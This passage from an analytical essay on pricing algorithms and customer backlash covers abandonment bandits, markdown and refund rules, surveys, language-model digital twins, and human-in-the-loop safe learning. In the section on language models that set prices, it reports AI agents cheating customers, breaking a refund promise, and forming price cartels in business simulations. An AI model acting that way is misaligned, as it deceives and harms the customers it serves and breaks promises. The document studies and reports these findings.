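Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget, however, because the algorithm may have left conditions, such as customers' goodwill, worse than the baseline would have. With the persistent resentment assumed earlier, the delivery app earns $192,600 in its first week back at $10 after a four-week test, which adds only $2,600 to the budget instead of $10,000. After thirteen weeks at $10.50, it would earn about $180,600 in the first week back, so the budget would shrink by about $9,400 even though the app was charging its safe price.

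The method also requires the algorithm to observe the current state, but a seller cannot observe customers' goodwill. And it assumes that every state can eventually lead to every other, whatever the algorithm does, which is false if customers can leave for good.

### Customers who leave for good

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) studies a platform that earns more by asking more of its users, for example by sending more emails, but permanently loses a user if it asks too much. Each user has a hidden threshold. The platform earns a reward r(x) from an action x if x is at or below the threshold. If x is above it, the user leaves and the platform earns nothing more from them. F(x) is the share of users whose threshold is below x.

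It seems natural to start low and raise x gradually for as long as the user stays. But if each user's threshold is fixed and the platform knows F, the best policy is to choose one level at the start and keep it. That level maximises

r(x) × (1 − F(x)).

To see why, suppose the best plan for a shop were to charge $10.50 this week and $11 next week. Customers with a limit below $10.50 would leave this week at either price. The others would stay, which shows only that their limit is at least $10.50. If the plan is the best one, $11 must be the best price for that group. It was already the best price for them this week, so the shop gains nothing by waiting to charge it.

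Suppose the delivery app's customers have limits spread evenly between $10 and $14. Charging $11 drives away a quarter of them and earns $3 from each of the rest, or $2.25 per original customer, compared with $2 at $10. Charging $10 in the first week and $10.50 in the second before moving to $11 would lose the same quarter of customers in the end, but would earn only $2.00 and $2.19 per original customer in those two weeks.

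The best policy is more cautious if a customer's limit changes at random each period, because every offer puts all future sales to that customer at risk. Suppose limits are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the reward equals the price, and the seller values each period's reward at 90% of the previous one's. The best price is 0.50 if each customer's limit is fixed, and about 0.24 if it changes each period.

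A platform that does not know F can learn it by giving each new user a single level and seeing who leaves. With N users, the regret grows roughly as the square root of N. In a simulation with 2,000 users, another method did better by raising the level for each of the first 110 users until that user left, which revealed the user's threshold. A shop using either method would have to charge different customers different prices. In the model, people who leave also don't tell anyone else.

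In a "softer" version, a user may stay after the platform crosses their threshold, and the platform can see when it has done so. This makes it worthwhile to learn individual users' thresholds. The best policy narrows down a user's threshold by trying levels above and below it, but stops well before finding the exact value and then keeps to a level that seems safe. It starts at a higher level if offended users usually stay and a lower level if they usually leave. In one example, a user who would accept a level of 0.9 never receives an offer close to it.

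This depends on users signalling when they are offended. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh, 2021) models users who show their dissatisfaction only some of the time. Each user starts with a fixed stock of patience, which shrinks every time the platform crosses their threshold, whether or not they react. The platform can still learn, but its regret grows roughly as N to the power 2/3 instead of √N. It must also know how much patience users start with, and a shop has no obvious way to find out.

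*Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement* (Bastani, Harsha and colleagues, 2022) starts with some evidence that customers stop paying attention. An airline emailed travel offers to its loyalty programme members in seven campaigns over a year. Among 130,510 customers, those who received less relevant offers in the sixth campaign were less likely to click on the seventh, even after the researchers adjusted for the seventh's relevance. The data are observational, and Bastani and colleagues call the result suggestive.

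In their model, each customer has a minimum standard. Every time the platform recommends a product that falls short of it, the customer leaves with a fixed probability. No algorithm can keep every new customer, because nobody knows at the start what each one will tolerate.

Standard bandits do much worse than that. For some sets of products, they eventually lose every customer. They never completely stop exploring, so they keep making offers that a given customer finds unacceptable. If each such offer has a 10% chance of driving her away, the chance that she stays through thirty of them is about 4%. An algorithm that always recommends the product with the highest current estimate can fail too, because random variation in customers' responses can make a poor product look best.

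A simplified version of the problem is equivalent to that of a miner with several mines and one machine, which may break down permanently in some of them. The miner's best policy usually avoids the least promising mines throughout, even though one of them might contain a lot of gold. Bastani and colleagues apply the same idea to customers. Before the first recommendation, their algorithm uses data on past customers to choose a limited set of products that most people would accept. It then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm within that set. This keeps a large share of customers and finds the right product for them, but serves people with unusual tastes less well.

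The problem is less severe if customers come back. The paper's proof that no algorithm can satisfy everyone no longer holds when absences are short enough, about 100 rounds or fewer in a run of 10,000. Restricting the products still improved results in the paper's experiments.

A pricing algorithm could similarly rule out some prices before the first test. This is harder for a shop, because it has no record of how customers reacted to prices it never charged, whereas a film platform can learn from past ratings which films people dislike. The shop would have to get this information another way, for example by asking people.

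### Limits on how prices may move

Some pricing algorithms respect a fairness norm by following a fixed rule about how prices may change. They do not need to measure the cost of backlash, so the rule works however rare or delayed that cost is. However, following the rule increases regret. The table gives approximate figures for 10,000 customers or rounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

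| Rule | What customers resent | Regret without the rule | Regret with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few price changes | Prices that keep moving | 100 | 100 |
| No increases, demand is a straight line | Price rises | 100 | 100 |
| No increases, demand is a quadratic curve | Price rises | 100 | 464 |
| No increases, form of demand unknown | Price rises | 464 | 1,000 |
| Refund if the price falls within 300 rounds | A price cut just after they bought | 100 | 400 |

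Customers dislike frequent price changes, and a seller can avoid them while losing little revenue. Feng, Zhu and Jasin (2022), in *Phase Transitions in Learning and Earning under Price Protection Guarantee*, note that other researchers have achieved the best possible regret with a number of changes that grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of time. For a million rounds, that is about 2.6, so a handful of changes may be enough. Keeping one price for longer also makes it easier to work out which price drove a customer away.

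However, the seller must choose when to make the changes. *Adaptive Risk Mitigation in Demand Learning* (Pakiman, Chen and colleagues, 2020, revised December 2025) studies shops that can change prices only at fixed times. One reason for such a schedule is to keep online and in-store prices the same, since differences annoy customers. The danger is that many customers arrive while the shop is charging the wrong price.

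Their algorithm keeps a list of demand curves that could still be true. In its most cautious setting, it judges each price by the lowest revenue that any curve on the list predicts. As sales rule out more curves, it becomes less cautious. Its regret is at most twice the highest expected revenue per customer, multiplied by the number of customers who arrive before it identifies the true curve. If the shop could change its price after every customer, its regret would level off at a fixed amount.

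Pakiman and colleagues designed this caution for uncertain demand, and it would not work well for backlash. A seller could add to the list a demand curve that includes the cost of a scandal. But the seller would need many years of sales data to rule that curve out, and until then the most cautious setting would avoid the higher price.

**No price increases.** *Markdown Pricing Under an Unknown Parametric Demand Model* (Jia, Li and Ravi, 2023) analyses a seller who may only lower prices. It cites a study of restaurants' online menus by Michael Luca and Oren Reshef, which found that a 1% price increase reduced the average rating by 3% to 5%. Raising prices may therefore hurt a seller in a way that does not appear in the sales figures.

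A seller that can never raise its price again cannot undo a cut that goes too far. To learn the slope of a demand curve, it needs to try at least two prices, and if they are close together, it needs many sales to tell their effects apart. Testing prices that are far apart takes fewer sales, but the lower one may already be below the best price.

When one price is enough to identify the whole demand curve, Jia and colleagues recommend holding a price until the seller can calculate a range that probably contains the best price, then cutting only to the top of that range. Regret then grows as (log T)² instead of log T, where T is the number of customers. For 10,000 customers, that term rises from about 9 to about 85. More complicated demand curves require more test prices, which increases the risk of going too low.

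The rule also prevents a seller from learning how customers respond to higher prices. The delivery app, which already charges $10, could never test $10.50. It also couldn't raise its price to cover higher costs, even though most people in the Canadian survey considered that fair. Repeated markdowns can also anger customers who have just paid more, as they did at the catalogue retailer.

An absolute price ceiling limits how far a test may go and protects customers from extremes such as Uber's fourfold fares during the Sydney siege. If the best price is below the ceiling, the limit costs the seller nothing. If the best price is above it, the seller loses the difference in revenue between the two prices on every customer, so regret grows in proportion to time.

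Limiting how fast the price can rise costs much less. If the delivery app may raise its price by only 1% a week, it reaches $10.50 in the fifth week. Assuming orders fall linearly as the price rises, the app gives up about $72,000 of recorded margin before it reaches that price and none afterward.

A slow price increase may reduce backlash if it gives customers time to get used to higher prices, as they seem to have done at the vending machines. But if each customer's limit is fixed, as in Johari and Schmit's main model, a slow increase drives away the same people a few weeks later. The Canadian survey offers little support for small steps, since the size of a mark-up hardly affected the answers.

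Small price changes can be enough for learning. The algorithm in *Localized exploration in contextual dynamic pricing achieves dimension-free regret* (2024) begins with a general exploration phase that takes about √T × log T of its T rounds, or roughly 900 out of 10,000. It then tests only small deviations from its estimated best price, and only for a small part of the run. Small differences are harder to measure, however. In the straight-line model of Jia and colleagues, the error in the estimated demand curve is inversely proportional to the distance between the test prices. Testing an increase of 10 cents instead of 50 therefore takes about 25 times as many sales for the same precision.

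A seller can also limit how often it uses a test price. In one of the algorithms by Dai and colleagues, the seller offers a menu of prices in each of T rounds and gives each of two test prices a probability of only 1/T. The seller expects to use them about twice in total, so they cost almost nothing in revenue. This limit may reduce backlash less than it reduces lost revenue, because Instacart's shoppers objected to the existence of different prices, and a price that hardly anyone pays can still appear in a screenshot.

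**Refunds when prices fall.** Many retailers promise to refund the difference if they cut a price soon after a customer buys. This addresses the complaint of the catalogue retailer's customers. Feng and colleagues call it a partial remedy and study how it affects a learning algorithm. If the promise lasts M rounds, each customer ends up paying the lowest price charged in the round of the purchase or the M rounds after it.

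Ordinary bandits perform badly under this promise. They switch between prices often, and each cut can trigger refunds to many recent buyers, so their regret can grow in proportion to time. Feng and colleagues designed an algorithm that tests prices in long phases and coordinates the phases to avoid unnecessary cuts. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is the best possible:

√T + the smaller of M and T to the power 2/3.

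With 10,000 rounds, a promise of up to 100 rounds has little effect on regret. Between 100 and about 464 rounds, regret rises with the length of the promise. Beyond that, a longer promise does not increase regret further.

Refunds also change what the seller can see in its own records. Suppose the delivery app promises refunds for four weeks and then runs its four-week test. When the price returns to $10, the app has to refund 50 cents on each of 380,000 orders, or $190,000. The test had brought in an extra $150,000, so the app records a loss of $40,000. The app sees this loss as soon as the test ends and can tell which price caused it.

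Refunds don't help customers who resent paying more than last month, and they can make that problem worse. The app owes the $190,000 only if it lowers the price again within the four weeks. An algorithm that counts refunds as a cost could therefore learn to keep an unpopular increase in place, at least until the promise to the earliest buyers expires.

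## Learning the norm without causing a backlash

A refund promise or a ban on price increases helps only if it addresses something customers resent. A seller needs to know the fairness norm before it can choose a sensible limit.

The simplest way to learn the norm is to ask people. They can identify many violations in advance, and asking them costs little, whereas an algorithm that learns by trial and error may cause a scandal with each violation. If this is true, the seller should give its algorithm the norm as prior knowledge and have it learn only about demand.

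### How well the argument holds

Prior knowledge can prevent many scandals but not all of them. People could easily have foreseen some of the best-known ones, such as the scandal over Uber's fares during the Sydney siege, but others were much harder to foresee. A survey about fares would hardly have included a question about a taxi strike at an airport, and Walmart's critics were angry about something it was not doing.

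A survey is cheap. Kahneman and colleagues asked enough people the snow-shovel question to measure the size of the majority to within about seven percentage points. At $10 an answer, a survey of that size would cost the delivery app about $1,000, far less than it loses to scandals in an average week at the higher price.

The app can measure quiet departures fairly cheaply by comparing two fixed groups, but learning about scandals by trial is expensive, and the app might wait more than a decade to see one. The case for using prior knowledge is therefore strongest where the loss is rare and large.

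A survey can also miss price tests that would violate a norm and rule out ones that wouldn't. Suppose the app has 20 ideas for four-week price tests. Five would violate a norm and lose $250,000 each on average, and the other 15 would gain $150,000 each. Running them all would earn $1 million. If a survey correctly rules out four of the five bad ideas but also three of the good ones, the remaining tests earn $1.55 million. If it rules out seven good ideas instead of three, they earn $950,000, which is $50,000 less than the app would have earned without the survey.

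The main objection is that norms vary by market and change as customers get used to new practices, as they did for air fares. An airline that had banned variable fares because of an early survey might have kept the ban long after customers stopped caring, and an algorithm that never breaks a rule collects no evidence that the rule is out of date. This is a good reason to treat the norm as a starting estimate and repeat the survey, but a weaker reason to let an algorithm learn the norm from scratch, because it would face the same changes and gather evidence much more slowly.

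### Amazon's rule and what it costs

In 2000, Amazon tested different prices for the same DVDs. Customers found out by comparing notes, and the episode ended in refunds.

Amazon now splits products instead of customers in its price tests because, as Cooprider and Nassiri write, it does not show different customers different prices at the same time. The rule may have come partly from the DVD episode, or from legal advice or ordinary caution.

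Following the rule makes experiments less accurate, because shoppers switch between similar products in the two groups. In one past experiment, the usual comparison suggested that a new pricing policy increased sales by 1,420 units a day. Cooprider and Nassiri estimate that the direct increase was only 936 units a day, and that the policy also reduced sales of related products by about 404 units a day. Splitting customers instead of products would largely avoid this problem.

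Amazon can reduce the error by putting close substitutes in the same group. This cut the error by 30% on average in the paper's tests, but it makes small effects harder to detect. Amazon in effect accepts less precise estimates of demand in exchange for a lower risk of backlash. An algorithm could not have learned from sales data alone that this was a good exchange.

### What surveys predict

Surveys are good at showing which of several practices people consider less fair. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, asked 400 Americans to rate 19 common fees from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Among fees charged by food delivery apps, a "service fee" scored 3.91 and a "regulatory response fee" 2.69. A delivery app could use these ratings to learn which fee to avoid, without first charging customers either one.

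The answers also depend on what people know. Participants guessed a fee's purpose correctly only about half the time. They then saw the correct definition before judging whether the fee was fair, whereas most real customers would see only a line on a receipt.

Surveys are much less reliable for predicting what people will do. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) uses 57 surveys in which 9,300 people said how likely they were to buy personal care products. The average answer was 4 on a five-point scale, and the survey averages had a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the answers would hardly help a company tell a successful product from a failure.

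Stated anger sometimes matches behaviour. Anderson and Simester found that customers who seemed to think it unfair to pay more for larger clothes also bought less. But Lyft's experience with surge pricing shows that people may also keep buying from a company whose prices they hate.

Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, drives for the company every six weeks or so. In *CEO David Risher's annual letter to shareholders*, Risher (2025) describes driving a regular customer named Anne from Sausalito to her job in San Francisco. She told him she got up early to check the fare. At $20 she went to the office, at $40 she worked from home, and at around $30 she struggled to decide. That morning the fare was close to $30, and she went because it was a colleague's birthday.

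In Lyft's data, the trip would have counted as a successful sale at a high price. Risher writes that riders were still taking surge-priced rides, and that the difference between a grudging customer and a delighted one "doesn't show up on a dashboard". He says the conversation led him to decide to move Lyft away from surge pricing. Lyft recruited more drivers, which reduces the need for surges, and let commuters pay to lock in a price for a regular trip. The company calculates that riders paid over $400 million less in surge charges in 2024 than they would have at 2023 levels.

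Risher already knew about the norm before he spoke with Anne, and the conversation seems to have changed how much weight he gave it. Fortune (2026) reports that he learned from the conversation how strongly customers oppose surge pricing, but he wrote in his own letter that Lyft had known this for years. According to Axios' *Lyft CEO*, he told investors in 2023 that riders hated surge pricing "with a fiery passion", and the share of rides with surge pricing was already falling. He also told Axios that he would never be able to get rid of it entirely.

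Lyft had record numbers of riders in 2024, but this does not show how much they valued lower surge charges, because waiting times and cancellations, which had both annoyed customers, also fell that year. Lyft still faced other complaints about pricing after the change. In March 2026, the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Lyft 3.5.2026* (2026) raised the issue of prices tailored to what each person is willing to pay.

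### Simulated customers

A language model can answer a survey in seconds, and a seller could ask it about thousands of prices without any customer hearing of them. An influential early proposal, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023), put the snow-shovel question to a model. The first draft used GPT-3, and a later version repeated the exercise with GPT-4.

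The researchers gave the model one of six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and raised the price of the shovel from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination. The model rated larger increases as less fair, and it gave more lenient ratings with a conservative or libertarian outlook. With a left-wing outlook, it always rated the original increase to $20 as unfair or very unfair.

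This broadly agrees with the Canadian survey, but a seller would struggle to make a prediction from it. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical, so the overall share of "unfair" answers depends mostly on how many socialists and libertarians the researcher chooses to simulate, and nobody knows the political views of the original respondents.

Descriptions of the original study were probably also in the model's training data. To check whether the model was repeating memorized text, Horton and colleagues translated the question into ten languages. They also had GPT-4 write new stories, such as one about a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday, and some designed to change the answers. The political pattern mostly held, although in translation "liberal" agents were slightly more tolerant than moderate ones. The result therefore doesn't depend on the snow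 shovel story, but the researchers had no matching human surveys to test whether, for example, answers in Japanese match what people in Japan think.

Horton and colleagues recommend simulations mainly for trying out ideas before asking real people. In a separate test with games about sharing money, they chose a mix of simulated personalities whose choices matched people's in simple games. The mix then predicted people's choices in more complicated games with about half the squared error of the unadjusted models. A seller could similarly use a small human survey to correct a much larger simulated one.

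Peng and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with people, using "digital twins". Each twin is a language model that is given one person's answers to more than 500 questions and is then asked to predict that person's answers to new ones. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20. The twins' average answers were about as accurate as the average of ten real people, so the $1,000 survey would be far more accurate.

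The fee survey was one of these studies, and its results were better than that figure suggests.

| Fee | Average rating by people | Average rating by twins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel: using the minibar fridge for your own things | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Tickets: delivery | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Food delivery: regulatory response | 2.69 | 2.59 |
| Food delivery: express | 3.64 | 3.00 |
| Food delivery: service | 3.91 | 3.86 |
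| Car rental: toll transponder | 4.15 | 3.27 |
| All 19 fees | 3.28 | 3.27 |

Across the 19 fees, the two sets of averages correlate at about 0.64. The twins were therefore much better at predicting which fees people in general dislike than at predicting any one person's views. Three of the four fees that people considered least fair were also among the twins' lowest four. The exception was the ticket delivery charge, which the twins rated fifth fairest. A ticket seller that relied on the twins would have missed one of its customers' strongest complaints.

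The twins also disagreed with one another much less than people did, with half the standard deviation. This matters because a backlash can begin with a small, furious minority. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites industry tests in which models became less accurate as they simulated narrower groups.

Researchers disagree about the direction of the errors too. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that twins behaved more like the perfectly rational person of economic theory than like human decision-makers. Peng and colleagues' twins identified 99.9% of the fees correctly, so they would be unlikely to reproduce a backlash that began with a misunderstanding.

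*Outraged AI* (2025), by contrast, found that models punished unfairness more often than people did and were less sensitive to the cost of punishing. They became much more likely to punish when a split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, but that likelihood barely changed as the split became more unequal. Customers simulated with such models would overstate the backlash to a small price increase and might react no more strongly to a large one. A seller cannot correct for these errors with a single adjustment, since some models seem to understate the backlash and others to overstate it.

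Newer models may well do better. The delivery app could check by asking a hundred customers the same questions and comparing their answers with the models'. But both sets of answers would be stated opinions, and neither would show who actually leaves.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can now set prices in addition to judging them. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that several commercial services already offer fully autonomous AI pricing and that Amazon's assistant for sellers can adjust prices with the seller's approval. If such a model can predict that people will condemn the snow-shovel increase, it might avoid similar increases without being told to.

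No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, for instance by telling a model with a stock of shovels to maximise profit during a snowstorm. The closest evidence comes from *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which simulates markets where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as a car mechanic does. Self-interested sellers and sellers with no stated objective often cheated at nearly every opportunity. Markets worked best by far when the researchers told the sellers to care about others.

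A model that has learned a norm therefore won't necessarily follow it, at least in this setting. The selfish sellers tended to charge less than sellers in experiments with people, so a low price does not show that a model is treating customers fairly.

Tests of simulated shops show a similar pattern. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, setting prices, ordering stock and handling refund requests. Its score is the amount of money it has at the end, according to Epoch AI. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then did not pay it. In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven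 AI Risks*. The model also recognised that price-fixing could be illegal, but later moved towards it.

Refusing a refund breaks a promise to a customer, which is close to what people resent in pricing. Price-fixing is weaker evidence because customers may never find out about it. The test's main limitation is that its score counts only money. If simulated customers do not hold a grudge or warn others, cheating them is the best strategy. A model might behave differently if cheating were likely to lose it their business.

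Behaviour also varies considerably between models. Andon Labs, which runs these tests, found that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than earlier models and also earned less (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). Prices also depend on how a seller uses a model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) concludes that the same model may charge competitive prices in one deployment and much higher ones in another.

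An early model made the opposite mistake with real customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions to generate profits. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because of ill-judged discounts. Customers could message the model directly, so the discounts may reflect giving in to requests more than respecting a norm.

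A seller that wants a model to respect a norm should therefore state the norm explicitly and check the prices the model sets. Training can also help. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models trained on moral preferences quickly lowered their prices when the researchers prompted them to compete, while models trained to be purely rational sometimes kept their prices above the competitive level.

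### Learning by asking

An algorithm can also learn a norm while it works, by asking a person before it does anything unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this approach for irreversible errors. In each round, the algorithm sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

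The algorithm never observes these payoffs, because a seller can see whether a scandal happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To make this possible, Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the algorithm copies an answer from situation x′ in situation x, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice by at most

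L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, in the worst case an algorithm must keep asking the mentor in a substantial share of rounds, or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. But if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn from examples, such as "raise the price only when costs rise", both the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks and the total added risk of catastrophe shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

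*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to algorithms that must also earn a high reward. The algorithm first chooses a default action, then looks for a similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the same action. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and remembers it. It also occasionally asks at random in familiar situations, which improves its default choices.

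Over T decisions, the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. The table leaves out constants and other factors, so it shows only how the number of questions grows.

| Features | Questions in 10,000 decisions | Questions in 1 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 (10%) | 32,000 (3%) |
| 2 | 2,200 (22%) | 100,000 (10%) |
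| 5 | 4,600 (46%) | 316,000 (32%) |
| 10 | 6,600 (66%) | 534,000 (53%) |

The added risk also falls slowly. Halving it takes about 16 times as many decisions with one feature and about 4,000 times as many with five. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that giving it some answers at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions. A seller could get such answers from a customer survey.

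The main advantage of this method for backlash is that the algorithm does not learn from rewards, so it doesn't matter whether the loss would arrive late, happen once in 200 weeks or come without a label. The results depend instead on how good the mentor is. The algorithm is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, so a manager who misjudges customers will teach it the same mistakes.

### Sending a price to a person

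A pricing system could use the same logic before it publishes a price. Suppose the delivery app's algorithm proposes raising the price from $10 to $10.20 for everyone because ingredients cost 20 cents more. A manager has already approved $10.25 after a 25-cent rise in costs, so the system publishes the new price automatically. Now suppose the algorithm instead proposes $10.20 during a flood, when costs have not changed. No approved case resembles this one, so the system sends the price to the manager and keeps charging $10 until the manager answers.

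Deciding which cases are similar is the hard part. People judge the same increase differently when costs have risen, so any measure of similarity must include the reason for the increase as well as its size. For the app, the measure might include the change from the usual price, the change in costs, whether there is an emergency, whether other customers are paying less, and how recently the price last rose.

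With those five features, the formula suggests about 4,600 questions in 10,000 decisions. At five minutes per question, answering them would take nearly ten weeks of full-time work. A supermarket that changes 400 prices a month would spread this work over about two years, which seems manageable. A ride-hailing company that changes fares every minute could not use the method for individual fares, but it could still ask about general rules, such as how far fares may rise in a storm.

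This check comes before anyone has seen the price, unlike an alarm that goes off once customers are already angry. An unnecessary question takes only a few minutes, so the seller can tolerate many of them. A language model could answer the easy ones. Some models flag even slight unfairness, so they might send too many prices to a person, but that does less harm than sending too few.

When nobody is available, the algorithm can stick to what is safe. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a program that either follows its existing policy, whose losses have no limit, or abstains and earns zero. For a seller, abstaining would mean keeping the usual price. They prove that a program that always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can learn well, because it has no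 safe way to experiment.

Their algorithm experiments only in fairly familiar situations. It divides these into small groups and stops acting in a group once the results show that acting does harm. This works for losses that show up in ordinary results, but because the algorithm learns from rewards, a scandal that happens once in 200 weeks is still hard for it to detect. A person who recognises an unfair price can rule it out without waiting for a scandal.

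Both approaches also assume that the right answer in a given situation stays the same, but customers' norms change. A manager's approval or refusal should therefore expire. Once a year, the app could ask the manager again about each kind of increase, alongside a new customer survey. If customers had come to accept variable meal prices as they have accepted variable air fares, the survey could show this before the app changed any prices.
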